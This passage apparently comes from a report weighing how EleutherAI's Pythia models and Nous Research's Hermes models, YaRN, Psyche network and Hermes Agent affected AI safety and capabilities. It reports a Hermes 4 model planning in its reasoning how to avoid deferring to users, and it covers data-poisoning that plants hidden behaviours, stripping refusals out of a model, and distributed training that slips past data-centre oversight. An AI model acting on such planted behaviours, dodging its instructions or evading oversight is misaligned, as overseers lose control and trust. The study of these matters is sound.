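The Pythia models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained two of each size, one on the Pile and one on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. In each step, the model predicted the tokens in 1,024 passages before the training software adjusted the weights once. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model's weights: one before the first step, one after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one after every 1,000 steps.

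EleutherAI trained all eight models in a set on the same passages in the same order, and published software that lists the contents of every batch. A researcher with the checkpoint from step 50,000 can therefore look up which passages the model had been trained on by then and which came later. If the largest model behaves differently from a smaller one, different training data can't be the cause.

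No earlier public suite allowed all of this. GPT-J and the GPT-Neo models were trained on slightly different versions of the data in different orders. Meta had published as few as two checkpoints for some of its OPT models and kept the data private. BLOOM came closer, but when training went wrong, its developers went back and skipped the passages that caused the problem, and they did not document the resulting differences between models.

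Biderman and colleagues trained the whole suite twice to make the models consistent. In the first version, three of the models had used larger batches than the rest, and the two largest had followed a different schedule for the size of each adjustment. The team expected the corrections to change little, but retrained everything and repeated its experiments. All this took 544,280 hours of processor time, or about 62 years on a single processor. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the computing time. The same computing power could have trained the largest model seven times, and a group that wanted the strongest possible model would have used it for one bigger run.

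Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 70.5% on LAMBADA, 76.0% on PIQA and 63.9% on Winogrande, about the same as EleutherAI had reported for GPT-J, a model half the size and almost two years older. Meta's stronger LLaMA was already circulating when Pythia came out. Pythia therefore did not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it offered little new capability to anyone who could already run GPT-J.

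### Does it matter when a model reads a passage?

The Pythia paper includes three studies that the team could not have done with earlier public models. In one, they tested whether models memorise text from late in training more than text from early in training. Several of the researchers expected this, because a model has had less time to absorb late text into its general knowledge. If they were right, a developer could protect private data by placing it at the start of training.

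The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of every training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorised passages in each batch of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If a batch contains λ memorised passages on average, the chance that it contains exactly k is

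P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

If batches averaged two memorised passages each, the Poisson formula would predict none in about 14% of batches and five or more in about 5%. If models memorised late passages more often, the last batches would contain many and the first ones few, so the counts would vary more than the formula predicts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the formula fitted extremely well, with and without duplicates in the data. This rules out a large trend over the course of training, though the comparison could miss a slight one.

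Developers therefore can't prevent a model from memorising a passage by changing when it appears in training. Placing sensitive text early can still help, because they can then test for memorisation before paying for the whole run. The result may apply only to exact recitation. In *Position*, a later paper that argues for studying how models develop, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that late training data generally has more influence on a model's behaviour.

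### Changing the pronouns

Another study tested whether a small change in the training data would make a model less biased about gender. The researchers repeated the last 7% of training with the same passages in the same order, but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. They did this for models of four sizes, and for the 1.4-billion-parameter model they also did it with the last 21%.

The researchers measured the effect with two tests. In WinoBias, the model is given a sentence, such as one in which a mover greets a librarian, and has to pick "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". CrowS-Pairs tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. Bias fell on both tests at every model size. On WinoBias, the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. The models became only marginally worse at predicting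 text.

Only the pronouns changed, so they must have caused the difference. Comparing models trained on different data would give much weaker evidence. The size of the effect is less certain. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 more small models with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and what goes into each batch. Bias scores varied a lot between otherwise identical models, and the researchers suspected that the tests were unreliable. One of those tests was a version of CrowS-Pairs, so the WinoBias result deserves more trust. Changing the pronouns is also a crude remedy, since a model that leans the other way is still biased.

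### When word counts begin to matter

Razeghi and colleagues had shown that GPT-J did better on arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared often in the Pile. Researchers used Pythia to test when during training this pattern appears and in which models. They gave the models multiplication problems and measured how much better each one did on the most common tenth of numbers than on the rarest tenth. The table gives this gap in percentage points for models shown four worked examples first.

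| Training step | 160 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

A quiz test showed a similar pattern. Biderman and colleagues describe a marked change after step 65,000, when accuracy in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to correlate with how often the relevant terms had appeared in training. The change looks more gradual in the multiplication figures, with a clear gap in the larger models by step 39,000. In both tests, the small models showed little of the effect because they could hardly do the task.

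This study is hard to assign to safety or capabilities. It warns that a model can seem to reason when it has mostly learned common cases, which matters to anyone who relies on its answers. It also suggests that developers could predict whether a model will learn a fact by counting how often it occurs in the data, and they can use that advice directly to make a model more knowledgeable.

### Forecasting what a model will memorise

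Training a large model is so expensive that developers want to know in advance whether it will leak private text. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used Pythia to test two ways to predict this without a full training run. One is to see what a smaller model memorises from the same data, and the other is to test the large model partway through training.

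Recall is the share of the passages memorised by the finished 12-billion-parameter model that the forecast correctly predicts. It matters most because a missed passage may ruin a model that took a lot of compute to train, while a false alarm wastes only a small trial run. The table gives compute relative to the full run, on the usual assumption that it grows with parameters multiplied by tokens.

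| Forecast from | Cost | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 70-million model | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1-billion model | 8% | 51.2% |
| Finished 6.9-billion model | 57% | 79.5% |
| 12-billion model, early checkpoint | 16% | 50.0% |
| 12-billion model, middle checkpoint | 58% | 71.1% |
| 12-billion model, late checkpoint | 86% | 91.6% |

The two methods are not exactly comparable, because the checkpoint figures cover only the text from the first 16% of training. But neither method is both reliable and light on compute. When a small model memorised a passage, the large one nearly always did too, but the large model also memorised many passages the small one had not. A developer who tests only a small model could easily conclude that sensitive text is safe when the large model would memorise it.

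Three years later, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found earlier warning signs in the same models. For each Pythia size they studied 128 passages, half of which the finished model could recite. They asked how each piece of training data changes the model's error on a given passage. At one step, that change is

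−|g| |u| cos φ

Here g points in the direction in which the passage's error rises fastest, u is the adjustment that the training software subtracts from the weights because of the piece of data, and φ is the angle between them. Because the software subtracts u, the error falls most when u is large, when the passage is sensitive to changes in the weights, and when g and u point in nearly the same direction, so that cos φ is close to 1.

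When the 1-billion-parameter model memorised a passage, training on that passage had adjusted the model in a direction unusually close to the one needed to recite it. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the Pile, about 0.25 for memorised passages that occurred less often, and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. Training on other data tended to erase the frequently repeated passages, so the model retained them only because it saw them again. Other data did little to erase the rarer memorised passages, which helps explain why removing duplicates reduces memorisation without eliminating it.

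At step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, a simple classifier using these measurements could predict with 90.6% accuracy which passages the 1-billion-parameter model would memorise. A classifier using only how well the model predicted each passage reached 84.4%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 88.3% and 77.3%.

That is much earlier than the 2023 forecasts, but the test was much easier, because half the passages in the sample were memorised, and such passages are rare in real training data. If a model memorised one passage in 100 and the classifier were right 90% of the time on both kinds, then out of 10,000 passages it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990, or 11 false alarms for every real one. Eichin and colleagues present the classifier as a check on their explanation, and say that computing their measurements for a whole training set is infeasible. They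 also failed to reproduce 10–20% of the passages listed as memorised in the earlier study, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers, which can change the result when the definition requires 32 perfect tokens.

Both studies needed the training data and the checkpoints, and the 2023 study also needed the range of model sizes. They are therefore clear examples of safety research that Pythia made possible for outsiders. A company with its own checkpoints could have done the same work, but it would have had little reason to let anyone else check it.

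### Sparse autoencoders and poisoned data

Pythia's special features mattered less to some other well-known safety work. One problem in interpretability is that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It takes the numbers x inside one layer and turns them into a longer list f, in which most entries are zero:

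f = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W and b are weights that the autoencoder learns. It then rebuilds the original numbers as x̂ = Wᵀf. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + α(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. The constant α sets the balance between them. If the method works, each entry stands for one recognisable idea, which researchers call a feature.

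*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the papers that brought this method to language models, and its experiments used small Pythia models. CoreWeave supplied computing power for the project through EleutherAI. The method needs a model's weights but not its training history, so GPT-2 would mostly have worked too. Anthropic published similar work on a small model of its own a few weeks later. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of research, the method worked at the scale of billions of parameters by mid-2024. Pythia made the early experiments convenient, but the method would have been developed at about the same time without it.

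The features may also be less reliable than they look. Biderman and colleagues (2026) point out that autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features from the same model. Researchers then can't be sure whether a feature comes from the model or from the autoencoder.

Leading institutions have also used Pythia to study sabotage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. They trained 72 models from scratch for their main experiments. For further tests, they resumed training from Pythia checkpoints instead of training more models from scratch. The main finding did not depend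 on Pythia, but the additional tests made it more convincing, and even a team that included researchers from a leading company found EleutherAI's models useful.

It is not fully clear how faithfully anyone can resume a Pythia training run, because researchers disagree about whether the optimiser states are available. These are the running averages that training software uses to set the size of each adjustment to the model. Souly and colleagues say that EleutherAI published them, but Eichin and colleagues say they are unavailable and had to estimate some of them.

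Much other research on Pythia is basic science that belongs to neither safety nor capabilities. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seeds, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks how attention learns to handle words with several meanings. Such work may eventually help someone predict dangerous behaviour or build a better model, but counting it as safety research would overstate Pythia's contribution to safety.

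### Capabilities research and products

The features that make Pythia good for science also make it a good baseline for new designs. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a type of language model that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far, so it needs much less computation to process long texts. They trained Mamba on the Pile, splitting the text into tokens the same way as Pythia and using the same number of tokens, so any difference in scores probably came from the design. The Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters beat the Pythia model of that size on standard tests, and its average score was slightly higher than that of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion.

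This is capabilities research, and Pythia saved Gu and Dao the expense of training large models just for comparison. They trained some smaller ones themselves, so they could probably have managed without Pythia. They needed only the finished models and the public data. The 154 checkpoints, which make Pythia unusual, matter far more to people who study how models learn than to people who want to show that a new design scores higher.

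Developers also built chatbots on Pythia. In April 2023, Databricks built the second version of Dolly by fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 15,000 examples that its employees had written. This let the company offer Dolly for commercial use without relying on text from OpenAI's models. That same month, OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, used the same Pythia model for one of its first chatbots.

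Neither product was nearly as capable as frontier models. Their makers chose Pythia, as others had chosen GPT-J, largely because its licence allowed commercial use. Pythia lost that advantage in July 2023, when Meta released the stronger Llama 2 under terms that most companies could accept, so its contribution to commercial chatbots lasted only a few months.

EleutherAI also learned things about training that developers could use. Researchers generally believed that small models need small batches. For models below 1 billion parameters, Biderman and colleagues used batches four to eight times the usual size without trouble. Larger batches let more processors work at once, so a developer with enough processors can train several times faster. This helps people who build small models, but the developers of frontier models already used large batches.

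The extra training runs by van der Wal and colleagues may turn out to be more useful. Two of the ten models with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in error during training, and the researchers identified early signals of this instability. Any company would like to know early that an expensive run is going wrong. But the researchers tested these signals only on small models, and a large developer can learn from plenty of its own failed runs.

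### Does interpretability help capabilities?

If interpretability mainly helps developers build stronger models, a suite that encourages it could do harm even when every user intends to work on safety. Interpretability has helped developers in this way in at least one documented case. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. For example, a model that has read "Mrs Dalloway" once can use an induction head to complete a later "Mrs". The researchers linked these heads to the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

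Gu and Dao turned this discovery into a test for Mamba. Older designs without attention were bad at such copying, but in the test Mamba could do it even in texts thousands of times longer than those it had trained on. So a finding from a safety-minded team helped capabilities researchers decide what a new design must be able to do.

The benefit was probably small. Designers already had similar tests of whether a model could recall something from earlier in a text, and they learned from the discovery what to check but not how to build it. Anthropic had also studied its own models, so the benefit can't be attributed to Pythia. Most interpretability research is still far from giving engineers instructions they could follow. Biderman and colleagues complain in their 2026 paper that most of it describes what a finished model computes but doesn't explain why the computation developed or how to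 produce it deliberately.

That defence will weaken if they succeed. They set out three goals for the science of training, each harder than the last: to predict a model's properties, to correct a run that is going wrong, and to design a training process that reliably gives the desired result. They mention avoiding failed runs as one benefit of good predictions. A developer who could do all this might prevent a model from becoming deceptive, but could also make it more capable at lower cost. So far, people have learned more from research on Pythia about memorisation, bias and the timing of learning than about how to improve a leading model, partly because the science is young.

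### Do results on small, old models carry over?

Much of Pythia's value for safety depends on whether its lessons apply to larger models, and some general patterns seem to. Tigges and colleagues, cited in the 2026 paper by Biderman and colleagues, followed several known mechanisms through training in models of different sizes and found the high-level mechanisms consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues write that these mechanisms emerged after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens in Pythia models regardless of size. Their own runs with different seeds also went through similar phases of learning.

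Answers to individual multiple-choice questions vary much more. Models that differed only in their seed had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical answers. Two such models can therefore have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Similarly, a dangerous answer from one Pythia model is weak evidence that another model will give it.

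Some findings also depend on model size. The link between accuracy and word counts hardly appears in models below 2.8 billion parameters. A 70-million-parameter model misses four fifths of what the largest Pythia model memorises. Eichin and colleagues could stop models from reciting a sample of memorised passages by disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention part), but only at sizes up to 1 billion parameters. They leave open whether any of their results hold above 6.9 billion.

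The Pythia models are smaller than current models, and EleutherAI only pretrained them, so they never learned to refuse requests, use tools or carry out long tasks. Researchers can't use the original models to study how training for those behaviors goes wrong. EleutherAI also trained them on far less text than later models. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, 50 times as many as Pythia. Pythia is still useful for developing methods and testing theories about pretraining, but researchers need to repeat the work on a current model before relying on the results.

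### Have deployed models become safer?

Barez and colleagues centre their survey on whether understanding how models work actually makes them safer. They discuss several possible uses for this understanding, such as editing what a model knows, steering its behaviour from inside and monitoring it for signs of trouble. But they write that it is not clear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that ordinary testing handles badly. The risks they list include false confidence from a partial explanation and the diversion of effort from other safety work. Biderman was a senior adviser on the survey, and several other contributors work on interpretability, so this caution comes from within the field.

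None of the Pythia studies described above reports a change to a deployed model. They could still have influence, since a company that reads about memorisation or poisoned data may check its own training data without announcing it. But developers still usually correct bad behaviour after training. Biderman and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which mostly drew white men when users asked for a chief executive. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests and did not correct the model's underlying bias.

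The pronoun experiment suggests another approach, in which the developer changes the data and retrains part of the model. Outsiders can try this on Pythia, but for most commercial models only the developer has the necessary data and checkpoints.

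## Nous Research and the Hermes models

Nous Research builds its Hermes models for people who want an AI that does what they ask, whereas EleutherAI built Pythia for people who wanted to study language models. Each Hermes model is a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model from a larger developer. Nous started with Meta's Llama, and by early 2024 it had also released versions of Yi, a Chinese model, and of models from the French company Mistral. Other companies pay for the pretraining, and Nous contributes data, training methods and software.

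### How Nous made Hermes 3 and Hermes 4

Nous released Hermes 3 in August 2024 in three sizes, all built on Llama 3.1. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a training set of about 390 million tokens of instructions and answers. Nous took some of it from existing collections and generated the rest to cover weak points such as code, mathematics and role play. It filtered out badly formatted answers and answers in which a model refused a request.

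Nous fine-tuned the largest Hermes 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 128 processors in about 16 hours. The four passes over the training data added up to about 0.01% of the text that Meta had used for Llama 3. The model beat Meta's own chat version of the same model on nine of 17 standard tests and lost on the other eight. It did clearly worse on hard mathematics (31% against 36%) and on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge (54% against 64%). None of the 17 tests measured refusals or harmful answers. Hermes 3 behaved differently from Meta's version but wasn't more capable overall.

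Hermes 4 followed in August 2025, with about 50 times as much training data. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, wanted a model that could write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and such chains take up a lot of text. They generated most of the data with two programs. One of them, DataForge, usually works like this:

1. A language model rewrites a passage of web text as another kind of document. It might turn a Wikipedia article into a rap song.
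2. A model writes a task based on the new document, such as an analysis of the song or a programming problem inspired by it.
3. A model answers the task.
4. A different model grades the answer. If the answer fails, DataForge tries again, and after too many failures it drops the task.

The grader always has different weights from the model that answered, because language models tend to rate their own writing more highly. The other program, Atropos, gives models problems whose answers a computer can check and keeps only the attempts that pass. Some of the reasoning came from R1, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

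The table compares the largest Hermes 4 with R1 and with Cogito, another company's open-weight model of the same size. All three wrote out their reasoning, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Hermes 4 (405 billion) | Cogito (405 billion) | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 81.9 | 40.8 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 70.6 | 68.2 | 78.1 |
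| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4 | 40.9 | 71.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 91.4 | 90.4 |

Hermes 4 did not advance the frontier, and someone who only wanted the most capable open model had better choices among both large and small models. Hermes 4 scored below R1, which had generated some of its training data and which anyone could already download. Nous also made a small Hermes 4 from Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It got 55% on the mathematics test, while Alibaba's own version got 78%.

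### What the refusal scores measure

People who choose Hermes mostly want a model that refuses fewer requests. When Nous Research announced Hermes 4, it described the models as "unencumbered by censorship" and neutrally aligned, meaning they follow the user's values rather than the developer's. To measure this, Nous wrote RefusalBench, a set of 166 requests in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each reply is a refusal. A model scores a point for each request it answers, except in the three categories covering harm to children, human trafficking and self-harm, where it scores by refusing.

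Teknium and colleagues report the Hermes 4 and Qwen3 scores below. The scores for Hermes 4.3, a later model, come from *Hermes 4.3*, the description Nous Research published with it.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4.3 (36 billion) | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Hermes 4 (14 billion) | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4 (70 billion) | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 (405 billion) | 57.1 | 43.2 |
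| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 42.2 | 23.4 |

Grok 4 scored 51.3, the Llama model on which the largest Hermes 4 is built scored 21.7, GPT-4o scored 17.7 and GPT-5 scored 11.3. The Hermes 4 models and Qwen3 refused less when they reasoned before answering. Nous gives 59.5 as its best score before Hermes 4.3, but its own technical report lists 74.3 for the 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4, only 0.3 points below Hermes 4.3.

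Nous labels these scores as the percentage of questions answered, which isn't quite right because a model also gains points for refusing in three categories. The total doesn't show how often Hermes refused in those three, and it gives the same credit for answering a dangerous request as for answering a harmless one that other models refuse out of excessive caution. RefusalBench is good evidence that Hermes models refuse much less than their rivals, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm or benefit.

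### Should a model refuse?

Nous mainly argues that guardrails belong in the larger systems people build with a language model. In the Hermes 3 report, Teknium and colleagues say that a model can do very little by itself, and that people give it power when they build it into those systems. They also think a model that refuses on moral grounds shuts off whole lines of thought in advance, and write that "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime."

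Refusals do have drawbacks. When Nous tested Hermes 4 and its rivals on role play and political analysis, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 often interrupted plainly fictional scenes to point out that they were AIs, whereas Hermes stayed in character. Nous chose the examples, but novelists who have tried to write a convincing villain with a cautious chatbot will recognise the problem. There is also a political argument that if a few companies decide which requests are acceptable, they gain influence over what millions of people can write and ask about.

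The argument about systems works well for a business that runs a customer chatbot and can filter its inputs and outputs, but badly for a model that anyone can download. The person who builds the system may be the one who wants to do harm, and then nobody else can add a guardrail. Yannic Kilcher built the whole system himself when he ran bots based on GPT-J on 4chan. Nous also seems to accept that some refusals belong in the model, since it rewards them in three categories, so its disagreement with other developers is about how many categories there should be.

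Nous could reply that abusers don't need Hermes. Casper found that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models without safeguards, and fine-tuning the smallest Hermes 3 took only 147 processor-hours. That is a good reply for small models but a weaker one for the largest Hermes 3, which Nous needed at least 56 high-end processors to fine-tune. Few abusers have those, though few could run a model of that size at home either.

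Hermes 4.3 removes much of that obstacle. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* says the model performs close to the level of the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4 at half the size, and recommends compressed versions that fit on an ordinary graphics card. An abuser gets a fairly strong model that rarely refuses, runs offline and takes no skill to prepare. Someone else would probably have made a similar one from the same ByteDance model, but a company with paid staff is likely to do it better than a hobbyist and to keep doing it.

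### What safety researchers can get from Hermes

Nous doesn't give safety research as its reason for releasing Hermes, but safety researchers could still use the models. Hermes and Meta's chat models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained Llama models, so researchers can compare them to see how fine-tuning affects refusals. A model that rarely refuses can also write hostile messages for testing a filter. Nous also published every answer that Hermes 4 and the models it was compared with gave in the tests, so outsiders can check the grading.

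These are mostly conveniences. A laboratory that needs a model with few refusals can fine-tune a small one in a few days and know exactly what went into the training. Pythia's checkpoints would be much harder to replace. Nous starts from other companies' models, so it can't publish the pretraining data behind Hermes, and researchers can't use Hermes for studies like Carlini's on memorisation.

Some of Nous's own findings are relevant to safety. Teknium and colleagues instructed several models to stop flattering the user. Most became less polite on the surface but reasoned as before, while Hermes 4 began to plan in its reasoning how to avoid deferring to the user. They also replaced the word "assistant", which marks the model's turn in a conversation, with "me". Combined with a suitable instruction, this change often made Hermes speak as a person and an equal. These observations come from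 a handful of conversations. Nous presents the model's flexibility as a strength, and it is one for writers, but it also makes it hard to predict from a test how the model will behave in someone else's product.

Nous Research's *Nous Blog* describes two later projects. In one, researchers developed a way to find the neurons that drive a behaviour, using refusal as their example. A developer might use this interpretability research to make refusals more robust, but others might use it to remove them, which is closer to what Nous's customers want. In the other project, Nous retrained a Chinese model, Qwen3.8-27B, to "reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts. This is hard to reconcile with a promise of neutral models, but it shows that a small company can shift the values of a model that a much larger one has trained, which anyone who assesses open models needs to take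 into account.

### YaRN and longer texts

Nous made its clearest contribution to capabilities in 2023, when it was barely a company. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle et al., 2023) showed how to lengthen a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Nous and a third at EleutherAI.

Llama 2 had a context window of about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 words. It used rotary embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, each pair at its own speed. The slowest pairs don't complete a full turn within 4,000 tokens. If the model reads a text of 60,000 tokens, those pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and its predictions become much less accurate.

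The obvious solution is to slow every pair down by the same factor, which keeps all the angles within the familiar range but makes it harder for the model to tell the order of neighbouring words. For a text 16 times as long, each pair turns at one sixteenth of its old speed, so the fastest pair turns by less than 4 degrees from one token to the next instead of about 57. Earlier attempts of this kind stopped working when the window grew more than about eightfold.

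In YaRN, the slowdown depends on the pair. If θ is the angle by which a pair used to turn at each token, and s is the factor by which the window grows, the new angle is

θ′ = (1 − γ)θ/s + γθ

The value of γ depends on r, the number of full turns the pair makes within the original window. For Llama models, Peng and colleagues set γ to 0 if r is below 1 and to 1 if r is above 32. In between, γ = (r − 1)/31.

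Suppose the original window is 4,096 tokens and s is 16. A pair that turns once every 50 tokens completes about 82 turns in the window, so γ is 1 and its speed stays the same. A pair that turns once every 10,000 tokens completes less than half a turn, so γ is 0 and it slows to one sixteenth of its original speed. A pair that turns once every 256 tokens completes 16 turns, so γ is about 0.48 and it slows to about 52% of its original speed. The model can still tell neighbouring words apart, and no slow pair reaches an unfamiliar angle.

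YaRN also makes attention more selective by multiplying the scores that determine how much each token attends to the others. The multiplier is (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is about 1.6 when s is 16. High scores then stand out more, which probably helps because a longer text contains many more irrelevant tokens. The change adds no computing time.

The model still needs a little training to adapt to the new angles. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 for 400 steps on 64,000-token passages from books. Another 200 steps produced a version that could handle 128,000 tokens, although it had never been trained on a passage that long. They say the extra training used less than about 0.1% as much data as the original training, and that earlier methods needed ten times as many tokens.

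Large companies were using earlier versions of YaRN before the paper came out. Peng and colleagues had published these versions informally, one of them in a Reddit post, and Alibaba used the method from that post in its Qwen 7B model. They also recognised another of their earlier methods in Meta's Code Llama, but Meta had a different name for it, so its engineers may have found it on their own.

YaRN and its forerunners nearly fit Cottier's exception for methods new even to the leading developers, since they let any developer offer a longer context window without paying to train on long texts from the start. They probably sped up this advance by a matter of months. A hobbyist and a team at Meta had found the simpler method, which slows all pairs equally, at about the same time, and at least two other groups were working on the problem when YaRN appeared.

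The discovery also depended on open weights. Peng and colleagues worked out the details by experimenting on Meta's LLaMA models, which they could not have done through an API. Meta's release allowed outsiders to find an improvement that Meta and its competitors could then use. In this case, outside research achieved more than Cottier had thought likely.

### Training over the internet

Nous's most ambitious project could matter more than any of its models. Large training runs normally need thousands of processors in one place. Each group of processors works on a different part of the data and calculates how every parameter should change, and then all the groups average their results before the next step. For a model with 36 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes comes to about 72 gigabytes. Special cables inside a data centre carry that quickly, but an internet connection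 of one gigabit per second would take almost ten minutes, and a training run has thousands of steps.

DisTrO is Nous's method for greatly reducing the data that machines send each other. In this kind of compression, most of the numbers in an update are generally small and can be sent later, so each machine first sends a short summary of the most important changes. If the summary were a thousand times smaller than the full update, the exchange would take about half a second. The machines can also send one update while calculating the next, so the processors don't sit idle.

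The Psyche network puts this into practice. According to The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round for decentralized AI project*, Nous planned to pay people around the world in a cryptocurrency token for contributing idle computing power. The machines send their updates directly to one another, and Solana, a public blockchain, tracks the state of the training run.

To test Psyche, Nous fine-tuned Hermes 4.3 twice, once on the network and once in the usual way. The network connected 24 nodes in different data centres over the open internet and processed 144,000 tokens a second. Nous Research reports that the nodes lost no time waiting for updates. The version trained on Psyche did better on all 12 tests, though often by only a point or two. The two runs also used different methods for adjusting the weights, and Nous did each run only once, so the difference in scores may be due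 to the methods or to chance. Still, the result is decent evidence that spreading the work across data centres did not harm the model.

The scale was small. Nous fine-tuned a model that ByteDance had pretrained, and pretraining takes far more computing. At 144,000 tokens a second, the network would need more than three years to process the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. Nous says that Psyche can "dramatically reduce the cost of training frontier level models", but a run on 24 nodes doesn't establish that. The network needs as much calculation as a data centre does, so any saving has to come from using cheaper processors and not building a data centre.

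If the method does work at a much larger scale, it will be harder to control AI by spotting large data centres, which the ban on superintelligence that Leahy wants partly relies on. Someone could spread a training run over a hundred ordinary sites, and inspectors looking for one huge building with its own power supply would miss it. The run would also be hard to stop. The Block describes Psyche as a way to train "censorship-resistant" models, and a network with members in many countries has no single owner whom a government can order to switch it off.

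Governments could still track who owns the most powerful chips, because a distributed run needs at least as many processors as a central one, and someone has to buy them. Psyche's own runs are also easy to observe, because anyone can look up the records on Solana. A group that wanted to hide a run would use a private network instead, and could copy the idea from Nous, which has published the code. For now, those best able to evade oversight this way already control many chips in several places, and they are mostly companies and governments, not volunteers.

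### Hermes Agent

In February 2026 Nous released Hermes Agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The release contained no new model. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, the program can search the web, run scheduled jobs without supervision, remember earlier projects and hand parts of a task to copies of itself. The code is free for anyone to use and change. Users choose which model the program uses, and Nous sells subscriptions that include more than 300 models.

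The Hermes agent spread quickly. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, reports Nous's figure of more than 24 million clones (copies of the code) and the Wall Street Journal's figure of more than 22 million downloads. Neither figure is a count of users. Nous also estimates that the agent accounts for about 2.5% of all tokens processed by language models worldwide. That would be a very large share for a small company, but the estimate is internal, and Nous had good reason to present a high one while it was raising money.

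To demonstrate the agent, Nous had it reorganise its own code. Over about 19 hours, 1,393 copies of the agent shortened the main program by about a third, at a cost of roughly $19,300. Nous estimates that human programmers would have charged between $150,000 and $1.8 million. That range is wide, so the saving is uncertain, and shorter code isn't always better. Most of the ability also came from the underlying models, which Nous doesn't identify in its summary. An agent like this helps people do more with existing models, so it mainly contributes to diffusion. It may also have some effect on the frontier if engineers at leading companies use such tools to build models faster, but those companies have their own agents.

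Hermes Agent is also the kind of system in which Nous said guardrails belong. The product page lists one guardrail, the option to run the agent inside a sealed-off part of the computer. This protects the owner from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect other people if the owner gives the agent a harmful task. The owner can also delete any safeguard in the code.

### How much of this is still volunteer work

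The volunteers who met in 2022 made the first Hermes models, and early work on YaRN began in a similarly informal way. Nous became a company in 2023. By April 2025 it had raised about $20 million in early funding and another $50 million from the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm. In October 2026 it raised $90 million more from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund and Samsung. The Wall Street Journal reported that this round valued Nous at $1.5 billion, though Dina notes that Nous itself gave no valuation. The $1 billion figure from 2025 isn't comparable because it was the value of a token that Nous had not yet launched.

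The new money will pay for a version of Hermes Agent for businesses. Nous Research is hiring people to install it for customers, plan its features and measure how people use it, which are normal jobs at a software company. Outsiders still help, but many of them are companies too. Other start-ups, for instance, donated computing time for Hermes 4. Even the people who lend their processors to Psyche were supposed to be paid.

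So the record since 2024 provides little evidence of how unpaid groups affect AI, and more of how the groups themselves can change. EleutherAI turned towards research that companies had neglected, whereas Nous took venture capital, and its investors will expect it to sell more capable products.

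## Deep Ignorance and safeguards built during training

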